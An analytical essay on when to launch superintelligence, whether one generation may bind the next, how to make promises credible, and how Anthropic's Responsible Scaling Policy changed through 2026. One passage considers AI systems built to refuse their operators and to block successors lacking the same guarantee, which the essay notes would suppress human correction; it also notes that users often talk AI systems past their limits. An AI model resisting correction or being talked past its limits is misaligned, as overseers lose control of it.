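Even a delay of ten thousand years, a tiny fraction of a billion, could prevent an enormous number of lives. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost while humanity delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own. The supercluster contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. With computers running simulated minds, the loss could rise to about 10²⁹ lives a second.

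Bostrom concluded that, for a utilitarian, safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could realistically cause delays of only years or decades. A delay of 10 million years out of a billion loses 1% of the value, as does a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of never reaching them. He therefore calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He defines existential risk as anything that would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential, which includes some kinds of lock-in as well as extinction.

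Delaying AI doesn't always make a good future more likely, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen while people wait for safer AI. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs these risks against the one-time risk of launching AGI. Roughly, waiting is worthwhile only while each extra year lowers the launch risk by more than that year's chance of another catastrophe. Suppose the launch risk is 3% and falls by a thirtieth each year. Waiting another year then removes 0.1 percentage points of risk, so it isn't worthwhile if the yearly chance of another catastrophe is above 0.1%.

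Binder found, to his surprise, that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Better safety techniques could therefore backfire by persuading a selfish developer to launch while the risk was still too high for everyone else.

The 2003 argument also assumes that it matters whether possible people come to exist. On a "person-affecting" view, our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway. Bostrom acknowledged that someone who holds this view should put more weight on speed, because existing people will die of old age if technology arrives too late. He added that because today's choices affect who is born, they make hardly any future person better or worse off. Anyone who wants to preserve options for future generations has to reject this view, or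 at least not rely on it alone.

### What delay costs people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) adopts the person-affecting view and asks when it would be best to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure ageing and disease.

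His simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that after a successful launch their yearly risk of death would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

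This holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

A decision-maker can also launch later, when the risk is lower. Let *p* be the risk today and *k* the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The wait that maximises life expectancy is:

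*t* = (1/*k*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *k*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If this comes out negative, the best time to launch is now. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year cuts the risk by 2 percentage points. It also means that 2.5% of people die and lose their 80% chance of a very long life, which amounts to another 2 points. The two nearly cancel out, so the best wait is short. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results, among others:

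| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

These results depend heavily on the death rate. A constant rate of 1/40 means 2.5% of people die each year, but the actual figure, at 170,000 deaths a day, is about 0.75%. Putting 0.75% into the formula lengthens the 8.1-month wait to about eleven years. Eleven years is an overestimate, because today's population would die faster as it aged, but it suggests that the simple model overstates the losses from short delays.

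The results also depend on what people care about. For a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the table is to launch now. If people discount future years of life at 3% a year, the best wait becomes 29 years. If they also expect life after the launch to be twice as good, launching now is best again.

Under many assumptions, Bostrom's more detailed models favour quickly developing a system capable of AGI, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety to improve very quickly for some months once the system exists, because developers can study it and use its help, and then more slowly.

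Bostrom also models a pause during which developers test a system without knowing how dangerous it is. The system fails each test with a probability equal to the remaining risk. Under the best policy, developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than fixing a launch date in advance. This flexibility has option value in Arrow and Fisher's sense, but, as he notes, only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

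Häggström strongly disagrees with Bostrom's conclusions. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he fears that an AI catastrophe could kill him before he turns 65. The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A heart patient accepts the risk for herself, but whoever launches a superintelligence accepts it for everyone, including people who would have refused. Bostrom's defenders could reply that people who die during a delay didn't agree to the delay either.

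In his preface to the online edition, Bostrom warns that the analysis omits other important factors, including the effect on existential risk that was central to his 2003 paper. In a reply posted under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, someone who appears to be Bostrom adds that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct.

### Who pays for delay, and how to make it cheaper

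Delay harms some people more than others. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier AI launch, since they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. If a government gives extra weight to the worst off, as many people think it should, the best launch date is earlier.

One could answer that death at 85 is less of a tragedy than death at 25, so the young shouldn't have to bear a large risk for the sake of the old. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mostly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

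Those who favour delay would do better to reduce the harm it does to people. If specialised AI or ordinary medical research produced effective anti-ageing treatments, Bostrom accepts that delaying superintelligence for as long as 50 years might make sense, because most people alive today could expect to live that long. The effect depends on how much people value distant years. When he models a steep fall in the death rate just as AGI becomes available, the best pause grows only modestly if people discount future years at 3%. At 1.5% it can become much longer, especially where the risk from launching is still high. Governments can get some of the benefits of AI without an irreversible deployment, and each treatment they obtain this way reduces *c*.

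Delay can also close options itself. Among the many ways in which Bostrom thinks a pause could go wrong, several would leave later generations with less choice:

- **Enforcement could concentrate power.** A state that builds a strong control apparatus to stop AI development could use it for other purposes.
- **A temporary pause could become permanent.** Whenever the launch date arrived, the people in charge might find new reasons to put it off.
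- **Progress could build up behind the pause.** If chips and algorithms kept improving, AI might advance explosively when the pause ended, leaving less time to adapt.

He regards a pause by a developer with a clear lead as relatively attractive because it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. For the same reason, the pause may be too short to be much use. He says that nobody can currently tell who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months.

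### Successors who are unwise or captured

Lukas Gloor, in an article quoted by MichaelA, argues that people greatly overrate option value. He was responding to the argument that even those who mainly want to prevent future suffering should concentrate on preventing extinction, since our descendants could always decide not to settle space if they concluded that it would cause too much suffering. Gloor says that option value is greatest if careful and altruistic people control the future, but that most of the worst outcomes will already have been avoided in that case. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where things unexpectedly pass a point of no return and compassionate people never gain control.

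In the example, suppose there is a 60% chance that the successors are wise and always judge correctly, which makes waiting worth 50. In the other 40% of cases, a small group has seized power by then. If that group would deploy the system regardless of the evidence, waiting is worth 10 in those cases and 34 overall, which is still more than the 20 from deploying now. But a group that profits at everyone else's expense might deploy the system only if doing so would harm the public. Waiting is then worth −50 in those cases and 10 overall, so deploying now is better.

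Gloor thinks option value makes preventing extinction considerably, but not overwhelmingly, more important. He accepts that later people will know more and might discover something that changes which dangers look most serious.

The people deciding today may be unwise or captured too. The example assumes that the present government wants what is best for society and lacks only information. But a company that would make money in either case, or a president facing an election, might deploy even if the average result for society were negative. Future decision-makers don't need to be especially wise, only likely to choose better than the people who would otherwise decide now, and a general distrust of future governments doesn't settle whether they would.

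Gloor's objection counts against restraint that protects the option without regard to who will use it. In the example, if *r* is below 0.6, making restraint more durable makes the outcome worse, because an uninformed deployment would be better on average than the successors' decision. Even with good successors, improving their judgment can be more useful than strengthening the restraint. When *r* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.5, raising *r* by 0.05 adds 2.5 to the value of waiting, compared with 1.5 for the same increase in *s*. A government could raise *r* by funding independent tests and hiring people who understand the results, which is part of what advocates of "radical optionality" propose. It could also divide the final decision among several bodies, so that one captured office could not make it alone.

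## May one generation bind the next, and can it?

A government that postpones an irreversible decision about AI usually wants the delay to outlast its own term in office. Its successors never agreed to the delay. They may have no duty to maintain it, and even if they do, they may end it anyway. In 1789, the year their constitution took effect, Americans were already arguing about whether such a duty exists.

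### Jefferson's nineteen years

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another. He considered it self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is the right to use property and enjoy what it produces without using it up. He reasoned that if a man could load his land with debts that outlived him, he could spend the income of several generations in one lifetime, and the land would then belong to the dead.

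To work out how long a commitment may last, Jefferson imagined a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could bind themselves for 34 years, at 22 for 33, and at 54 for one. Real generations overlap, so he asked instead how long it takes for half of the adults alive when a decision is made to die. Using mortality figures from the French naturalist Buffon, he calculated that half of those over 21 would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. After that, he argued, debts, laws and constitutions expire, and anyone who enforces them is using force without right.

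The historian Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, calls the idea that the earth is a common stock for people to live on a cliché of the period. Jefferson turned it into a time limit on rules, calculated from how long people live. Adults now live much longer, so the same method would probably give more than thirty years today. If people stopped ageing, it might give no limit, although new generations would then face old rules whose makers were still alive to defend them.

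Jefferson anticipated the objection that a later generation can repeal any law it dislikes. He replied that a power of repeal would be enough only if the majority could always get its way "fairly and without impediment". He thought it could not, because people can't all assemble, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribery obstruct them. He concluded that a law that ends by itself is easier to control than one that somebody has to repeal. People make the same argument today for sunset clauses, which end a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

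### Madison's reply

Madison, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790), called the idea "a great one" but doubted it. He argued that a constitution that expired every 19 years would lose the respect that comes with age, that each deadline would encourage factions, and that the country would have no government if people failed to agree on a replacement in time. Letting ordinary laws expire would be no easier, because most property rights depend on them. Property would lose value as the deadline approached, and those who wanted the old rights back would struggle violently with those who wanted new ones.

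Madison also thought that Jefferson was wrong about debts. He argued that nature gives the living only the earth in its natural state, and that people who enjoy the improvements made by the dead owe something in return. A country may also borrow to repel an invasion that would have harmed its descendants for generations. Madison suggested that the young republic's own debt was perhaps mainly for posterity's benefit. His test was that the burdens passed on should not exceed the benefits, and he added that few of the burdens nations had inherited would pass it.

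Their deepest disagreement was about consent. Madison held that people who live under a law without objecting have tacitly agreed to it. He argued that if silence can't count as agreement, majority rule has no basis either, since nobody who turns 21 has expressly agreed to be overruled by a majority. Every law would then need a new unanimous vote whenever someone came of age. This is a strong argument against requiring express consent to everything, but it is less helpful for people who can't object because they haven't been born, or who could object only at great risk. Madison admitted that the doctrine of tacit consent could be dangerous.

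Jefferson and Madison both assumed that legislatures often deadlock. Jefferson feared that deadlock would keep bad laws in force if laws were permanent, while Madison feared that it would let good laws lapse if laws expired. The choice between permanent and expiring laws can therefore depend on which accident would be harder to repair. A ban on publishing a dangerous AI model's weights is safer as a permanent law, because if it lapsed by accident, somebody could publish the weights the next day and nobody could get them back. Emergency surveillance powers are safer with a deadline, because if they continued by accident, the government could use them to prevent their own repeal.

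Madison did not reject the principle entirely. He said he would be glad to see Congress announce it as a curb on "unjust or unnecessary burdens", but he had little hope that it would.

### Rules that make later choices possible

Two centuries later, the political theorist Stephen Holmes took up the same problem in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988). He asked why such an old framework should still have so much power, and why a minority should be able to prevent amendments. He answered that some constraints give people abilities they would otherwise lack. A majority can't decide anything until there are rules about who votes, when, and how to count the votes. A generation that inherits workable rules can work on its own problems instead of spending its time building a government.

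Defenders of constitutions often compare them to the ropes that held Ulysses. He wanted to hear the Sirens' song, knew it would make him steer onto the rocks, and told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his orders. On this view, a constitution holds the people to what they really want when panic or anger makes them want something else.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that this comparison misdescribes most constitutional disputes. Ulysses knew that he would temporarily lose his mind. Citizens who want to change a rule about free speech or property have usually just come to a different view, and many of their opponents hold the old view for equally debatable reasons. Waldron imagined a believer who settles her religious doubts, locks away her theological books and gives a friend the key, with instructions never to return it. If she later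 has new doubts and asks for the key, a friend who refuses is taking one side in her argument with herself, not saving her from madness. Waldron also pointed out that a rope works mechanically, whereas judges have to interpret a constitution, and they settle their disagreements about its meaning by majority vote.

His objection is strongest against vague rules that protect one side of a moral disagreement, and weaker where people can describe the temptation in advance. For example, a government might expect pressure to skip safety tests if a rival seemed about to deploy a more powerful system. It could require a month's delay and a second vote in that situation, without claiming that anyone who later opposes the rule is irrational.

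The social theorist Jon Elster made the Ulysses comparison famous in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), but by *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he had come to think that people who write constitutions often want to bind others, such as their political opponents, rather than themselves, and can be as passionate or self-interested as the people they restrain. A society also has nobody outside it to bind it, as Ulysses's crew bound him. *Parchment and Politics*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, asks what could bind a society instead, and why a popular president would obey limits that get in the way of what he wants to do.

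*Ulysses Rebound*, a thesis on constitutional precommitment, argues that a commitment doesn't have to be self-imposed and that both sides in the debate have wrongly assumed it does. If that is right, it answers the objection that later generations can't be committed to rules they never chose. They would still need a reason to regard those rules as fair, because people can also be bound by rules that serve only whoever wrote them.

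### Entrenching answers and entrenching procedures

Entrenching a rule means making it harder to change than an ordinary rule, for example by requiring a supermajority. A popular compromise is to entrench only procedures, such as regular elections, and let later generations decide policies, such as the tax rate.

However, a procedure that seems neutral can also settle questions in advance, such as who gets to decide. Norway's constitution of 1814 requires an amendment proposed in one parliament to be approved by two-thirds of a parliament elected later. At first only property holders and civil servants could vote, so the people with the most reason to change the rules had no part in the procedure for changing them. Those who could vote were at least able to use the procedure to include others, but *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) reports that the vote did not reach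 all Norwegians over 25, women included, until 1913.

Under the United States Constitution, no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. The rule is procedural, but it gives small states a lasting advantage in almost every Senate decision.

Some entrenched answers to moral questions protect later generations' ability to choose. Germany's Basic Law forbids amendments that would abandon human dignity or democracy. Human dignity is a moral commitment whose details are contested, but removing it would damage democratic procedure, because a majority that could lawfully imprison its critics could also prevent them from ever persuading a new majority.

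The immunity clauses in Fiji's 2013 constitution are harder to defend. They shield people involved in the country's coups from prosecution, and the constitution forbids amending them. They do nothing to help later Fijians correct mistakes. Norway's constitution forbids amendments that contradict its "spirit", which could be a reasonable safeguard or a veto over almost anything, depending on who interprets it.

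The distinction between answers and procedures is therefore only a matter of degree. It is more useful to ask whether a rule leaves later people better able to correct mistakes, including a mistake in the rule itself, and who may correct them. A law requiring that officials always be able to switch off an AI system running a public service passes this test fairly easily, while a law binding AI systems permanently to the moral code of 2026 fails it. A ban on publishing a model's weights is an answer to a policy question, but while it lasts it preserves a choice that publication would end, and legislators can repeal it if it turns out to be a mistake.

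### Why governments abandon their own best plans

Even if a generation has the right to bind the next one, it may not be able to. One reason is time inconsistency, where a policy that is best to announce today is no longer best to carry out later. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the classic account.

They give the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government announces that it won't pay for flood defences. But people know that once the houses are there, the government will want to protect them. So they build, and the government puts up dams and levees.

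The homeowners and the government can both act reasonably and still leave society worse off. Suppose, for illustration, that the houses are worth 5 to their owners, a flood would do damage worth 10, and a levee costs taxpayers 8. If people believed the government's announcement that it wouldn't build a levee, they wouldn't build houses, and society would neither gain nor lose. Once the houses exist, however, the government builds the levee because spending 8 prevents a loss of 10. The owners foresee this and build their houses. They gain 5 and taxpayers pay 8, so society is 3 worse off than if the government had been able to keep its word.

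In Kydland and Prescott's account, a government can consider all the future effects of its decision and still reach this outcome, because by the time it decides about the levee, the houses already exist and it is too late to discourage people from building them. The problem does not depend on corruption or on conflict between groups. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the surprising part of their result is that it holds even if every household is identical.

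A government could face a similar problem with AI. Suppose it promises to take a benefits system back from AI if the system proves unreliable. Departments that expect it not to pay for rehiring may dismiss all their staff and keep no paper records. When faults appear, taking the system back really is too expensive. The government would have done better to require departments to keep enough trained staff from the beginning, just as a ban on building in the flood plain works better than a promise not to build a levee.

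The ban has to be harder to lift than the original promise was to break, or it will be no more credible. The economist Henderson suggests that the US constitution and the independent courts that enforce it can help solve this problem. But binding rules also have drawbacks. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* notes that under a strict rule against bailouts, people would get no help even if a river that seldom floods swept away their homes.

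### Promises to people who cannot collect

Someone who receives a promise usually has ways to make the promiser keep it. A customer can sue a company that breaks a contract, voters can remove a government, and a lender can refuse to lend again. People who haven't been born can do none of this, and they can't offer to pay a company that is losing money by keeping its word.

Future people are also absent when others renegotiate a commitment. If a company and a regulator both find a safety rule inconvenient, they can agree to drop it. The people it was meant to protect have no chance to refuse and may never find out what they lost. Jefferson compared the relation between generations to that between independent nations, with "no umpire but the law of nature". He meant that later generations aren't liable for earlier ones' debts, but it also follows that they have no court in which to enforce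 earlier generations' promises to them.

Unlike independent nations, future generations can't threaten those who make them promises. In Patell and Guest's model of American restraint, the rival state can go to war if it doesn't believe the promise of restraint. Future generations have to rely on someone alive now to represent them, and that person can be careless, change sides or settle for too little.

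### Four ways to make a promise costly

There is little reason to believe a promise if the promiser loses nothing by making or breaking it. Patell and Guest discuss four ways to impose a loss on the promiser, which differ in when the loss occurs and whether its size depends on what the promiser later does.

| Type of cost | When the promiser pays | Does keeping the promise save money? | Example |
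|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it avoids the cost | A public vow, with a loss of reputation for breaking it |
| Sunk cost | At the start | No | Mobilising troops |
| Installment cost | Later, often over many years | No | Maintaining a military base abroad |
| Reducible cost | At the start | Yes, it recovers some or all of the cost | A deposit that the promiser forfeits by breaking its word |

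Real actions can combine them. Mobilising troops costs money immediately, but it also changes how much a state would lose by backing down or fighting.

Let *V* be what an aggressive government would gain by breaking its promise, and *m* the cost attached to the promise. If the government has tied its hands, it gets 0 by keeping its word and *V* − *m* by breaking it. It therefore keeps its word only if *m* is at least *V*. The same condition applies to a deposit that it gets back in full for keeping its word.

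If a government has sunk a cost *m* into a promise and would gain *V* by breaking it, it gets −*m* if it keeps the promise and *V* − *m* if it breaks it. Since *m* is the same either way, breaking the promise is better whenever there is anything to gain. A government that has spent billions on a gesture of peace has no less reason to attack afterwards. Installment costs have the same defect.

Making a sacrifice can show that a promise is sincere if only a sincere promiser would make it. Patell and Guest show that this usually fails for promises about overwhelming power. An aggressive government gains even more than a restrained one from keeping its rivals calm while it builds up its strength, so it will sacrifice at least as much. The sacrifice can work if an aggressive government would rather fight early than leave its advantage unused, and the penalty for breaking its word is large enough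 to make lying pointless. In most cases, though, the promise shows little about who is making it, and its credibility depends on the size of the penalty.

Reputation alone is a weak but real penalty for breaking a promise. States normally keep promises to each other partly because they will need to deal with each other again. A state that had far outgrown its rivals might not care about that, but it might still prefer being prosperous and admired to being feared as a tyrant, which would give its leaders some reason to keep their word. AI companies' public promises to hold back also depend largely on reputation. A deposit that is forfeited when a promise is broken works even if nobody is outraged, but someone must be able to withhold it from whoever broke the promise.

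### When the gain outgrows the penalty

An invented example shows how quickly the power-shift problem can defeat a fixed penalty. A company promises not to deploy a certain kind of AI system and deposits $1 billion, which it will lose if it breaks its word. At first, it would gain $200 million by doing so. The deposit is five times the gain, so the company keeps its promise. The gain then grows as the technology improves:

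| Years after the promise | Gain from breach, growing 20% a year | Gain from breach, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.20 billion | $0.20 billion |
| 3 | $0.35 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 5 | $0.50 billion | $6.4 billion |
| 9 | $1.03 billion | $102 billion |
| 10 | $1.24 billion | $205 billion |

If the gain from breaking the promise grows by 20% a year, the deposit is enough to deter a breach for eight years. If the gain doubles every year, the deposit is no longer enough in the third year. To deter a breach for ten years in that case, the company would have to deposit about $205 billion at the outset, when the gain from a breach is $200 million.

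Patell and Guest mention raising the deposit as the gain grows, which seems better. But each increase is a new promise, and the company will have less reason to pay as it becomes stronger, unless the penalty for refusing is also large enough. They also suggest depositing things that AI wouldn't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts, but it is hard to imagine a company or a country giving up dominance for them.

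A more powerful promiser may also be able to avoid paying the penalty. If *q* is the chance that somebody can collect it, the expected penalty is *q* × *m*. Even if the deposit always stays at five times the gain, restraint fails once *q* falls below one in five. A company might lower *q* that far by winning over the officials who hold its deposit, and a state might take the money back by force.

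### When the promisers change

The type-shift problem grows with every change of government. Suppose a new government takes office every four years, and each has a 10% chance of wanting to break an inherited promise. Over twenty years, the chance that at least one of the five governments will want to break it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, however sincere the original leaders were.

Patell and Guest calculate how much of this risk a rival would tolerate. If war would cost the rival *c*, and waiting and then being overpowered would cost it *V*ᴮ, it will hold off only if the chance *p* of the other side turning aggressive satisfies:

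*p* ≤ *c* / *V*ᴮ

If a rival would lose 10 from war and 200 from being overpowered, it will accept at most a 5% chance of being overpowered to avoid war. So the more catastrophic a broken promise would be, the less doubt about future leaders it takes to undermine the promise.

The formula assumes that aggressive leaders would break the promise despite the penalty. If the penalty were large enough to deter even them, a change of leaders would do no harm. The type-shift problem therefore gives promisers a reason to set penalties that would deter the worst plausible successor, rather than just the current leaders. Good people tend to find this insulting or unnecessary, and the power-shift problem means that it could be extremely burdensome.

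The formula doesn't apply directly to future generations, because they can't choose between war and waiting. They have to live with whatever chance of betrayal the present generation accepts for them.

### Making a breach impossible

A foreclosure guarantee makes a promise harder to break, without relying on a penalty. For example, a company that promises not to release a dangerous model can change its mind, but if it has deleted every copy of the weights, it would have to train the model again. Deleting the weights would protect future people even if nobody was willing to sue on their behalf.

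Patell and Guest describe two main versions for AI. Developers could ensure that a system lacks some dangerous capability, such as carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Or they could ensure that it has the capability but refuses to use it, even when its operator asks.

Developers cannot yet reliably limit what their AI systems will do. Users have often persuaded these systems to do things their developers tried to prevent. Outsiders would also have to check that the limits are real and that no secret data centre contains a system without them, but the developer would want to keep its methods private. Ordinary scientific research by an AI system could lead to new weapons, so a strict guarantee against this might have to prevent useful research too.

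Even a system with perfect limits might help build a successor that had none. Patell and Guest consider requiring each system to refuse to help create any successor that lacks the same guarantee. If this worked, the rule could last through any number of machine generations. But people need to be able to correct AI systems whose goals turn out to be wrong, and the guarantee would deliberately suppress that ability. Patell and Guest warn that the same technology could lock in badly chosen or malicious principles.

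A guarantee of this kind would solve the enforcement problem by making it impossible for successors to refuse, so Jefferson's complaint about the dead ruling the living would apply in full. Guarantees that expire are easier to justify. Hardware that held its owner to a set of rules for a fixed term, as in the proposal described in the first section, would let the next generation decide whether to renew those rules. Nobody has yet shown that such hardware would work against a determined state.

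### How long constitutions last

National constitutions are the best-studied attempt to bind later generations, and most have not lasted long. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) tried to identify every major constitutional change in every independent state except Britain from 1789 to 2006. They found 792 new constitutional systems, of which 518 had been replaced, 82 had been formally suspended, and 192 were still in force. They estimated that more than half of constitutions would not last 20 years. Another version of the paper gives a mean lifespan of 17 years, and their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, reports that only half last more than 19.

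That is almost exactly the term Jefferson proposed. But he wanted each generation to choose its own constitution calmly and on schedule, whereas in practice constitutions tend to end after wars, coups and other crises, when an ambitious leader may have the most say over the next one.

If constitutions had a constant yearly risk of ending and half of them lasted at least 19 years, that risk would be about 3.6% and roughly 1 in 38 would last a century. Ginsburg and Melton count only 14 that had reached 100 by 2014, out of more than 900 written since the American one. The 14 include New Zealand's and Canada's, which consist of several documents. This share of 1.5% makes constitutions look slightly more fragile than they are, because those written after 1914 had not had time to reach 100. But older ones did badly too, and only the American and Norwegian constitutions survive from the 37 that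 independent states wrote between 1789 and 1814.

A constitution's age is only a rough measure of how well it binds anyone. One that a dictator ignores but never formally suspends still counts as in force, and a replacement may keep much of the old text. When Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features, new ones had a correlation of 0.53 with those they replaced, where 1 means a perfect match. The correlation between versions of a constitution before and after a year of amendments was 0.98. Replacement therefore typically changes far more than amendment does, but it rarely discards everything.

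To explain why some constitutions last, Elkins and colleagues begin with a leader who wants more power than the constitution allows. The leader can obey it, change it through lawful amendment or favourable interpretation, or replace it. A crisis makes obedience less attractive. If courts, legislators and citizens are likely to resist, the leader has more reason to obey, or at least to use the lawful route. If the constitution is easy to amend, the leader has less reason to replace it.

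Their results broadly support this. Wars and other crises shorten constitutions' lives, while a legitimate adoption process and a flexible amendment procedure lengthen them. Ginsburg and Melton also report that constitutions last longer if they are detailed and if many people take part in making them. The researchers controlled for other risks, but countries choose their own constitutions, and a country whose politicians can agree on a detailed text may already be more stable. Elkins and colleagues acknowledge that easy amendment could also tempt a leader to overstep limits that a stricter procedure would have protected.

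Norway's parliament has made 316 amendments to the country's constitution, in 67 of the years since 1814. They turned a monarchy with real power into a parliamentary system, gradually gave every adult the vote, and in 1851 lifted a ban on Jews entering the country. Very little of what the founders meant to make permanent remains as they intended, and this flexibility is probably a large part of why their constitution survives.

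The American constitution has lasted a long time although it is hard to amend, lacks detail and was written by a narrow group. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009), in *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, compare it to Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who smoked until she was 117 and lived to 122. Just as her long life is poor evidence that smoking is good for people, the American constitution's survival is a poor reason to make other constitutions rigid.

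But a flexible rule may survive because lawmakers can amend away the protection it was meant to provide. This is often harmless, or even welcome, when the next parliament can reverse the change, but a single amendment is enough to allow an irreversible decision. If a law against publishing a dangerous model's weights lasted two hundred years but allowed publication for one week in the middle, its survival would not help anyone who had relied on it. Lawmakers could make most of an AI law easy to revise but require more, such as a second vote after the next election, for the few changes whose effects nobody could undo.

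## What became of AI companies' promises to hold back?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised in September 2023 to pause if its models became more dangerous than it could safely manage. It withdrew the promise in February 2026. Its board could change the promise at any time without legal penalty. But Anthropic published each version with its reasons, so outsiders can follow what happened to this promise better than almost any other.

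### The 2023 promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic described levels of dangerous capability in advance, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and set out the safeguards each would require. Under this policy, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

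To know when to pause, Anthropic had to test its models at least every three months. It also had to leave a safety margin, so that a model wouldn't become dangerous between tests. The board could change these rules after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors, but the trust could not veto a change.

Anthropic amended the policy several times before 2026. Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but extended the testing interval to six months. It also replaced tests fixed in advance with a general argument that a model was still far enough from a threshold. Anthropic (2026) explains in its public log of changes that frequent testing had led to rushed work. The log also lists cases in which the company had fallen short of the first version. One round of tests finished three days late,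 and in one domain the tests weren't designed to establish the safety margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that its policy needed more flexibility.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy followed on 14 May 2025. It no longer required the next security standard, ASL-3, to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic calls the revision minor, and it may have been, but the company made it just before it had to comply with the standard.

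The pledge also had an exception for competition. A footnote in version 2.2 of the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

### The rewrite of February 2026

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. It added that it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence that the threshold had been crossed, and that its assessment was more subjective than it would have liked. Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

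In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter safeguards are now mostly in the second category, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Three things replaced the general promise to pause:

- **A Frontier Safety Roadmap.** This lists safety goals that Anthropic can change. It describes them as public goals and "not hard commitments".
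- **Risk Reports.** Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes an assessment of its models' dangers and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify them.
- **Promises that depend on competitors.** Anthropic will still delay its most capable models in two situations.

In the first of these situations, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

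Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, so Anthropic has no duty to delay in the case that most people who worry about a race have in mind. Anthropic also decides for itself which situation it is in. A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic determines that it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report. This is a real check, since that argument could excuse almost anything. But Anthropic is required to get an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a safety researcher would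 consider important.

Some later changes did not loosen the policy. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought appropriate. Later that month, version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. By 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, its fourth revision in less than five months.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

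Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite is that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If a careful company pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do research on the most advanced models. Anthropic admitted that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The news site Semafor quotes an executive who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

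The blogger thezvi replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions. Someone might have joined Anthropic, or defended it in public, because it had promised to stop. Such people would take little comfort from the new policy being more realistic.

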